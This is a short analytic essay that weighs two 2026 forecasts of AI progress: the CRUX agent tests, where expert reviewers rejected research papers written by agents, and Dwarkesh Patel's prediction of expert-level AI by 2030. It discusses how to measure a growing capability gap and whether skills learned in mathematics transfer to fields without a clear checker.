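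Computer scientists Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan expect AI capabilities to keep improving quickly, but in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026) they describe "a growing chasm" between performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. Their project CRUX tests agents on long, messy tasks. In its first results, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the research papers that leading agents had produced.

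This is good evidence of a gap, but showing that the gap is growing would take at least two measurements of the same kind of work. The researchers plan to repeat the tests with newer models. If reviewers start accepting some of the papers within a year or so, a constant delay will look more likely than a growing one. Reviewers could keep rejecting the papers even if they were improving, and a verdict of accept or reject doesn't show how close a paper came, so it would help to have reviewers score the papers as well.

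Dwarkesh Patel, who argued in June that AI would have to learn on the job, has since come to expect faster progress. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, from November 2026, he expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. Earlier in the year, he would have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away. He changed his mind in large part because AI had advanced so quickly in mathematics.

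Mathematics has the best checker of any domain, so it is the least representative evidence Patel could have chosen for a claim about every field. The controlled studies give mixed results on whether skill learned from a checker carries over to work without one. His forecast is easier to defend for AI research, where many experiments produce a number, than for fields such as law or business strategy. But his forecast may not require direct transfer. If AI systems match the best human researchers within a couple of years, they could work on training models for judgment-heavy work, including building better learned verifiers. They would still need a way to check whether those verifiers were right.
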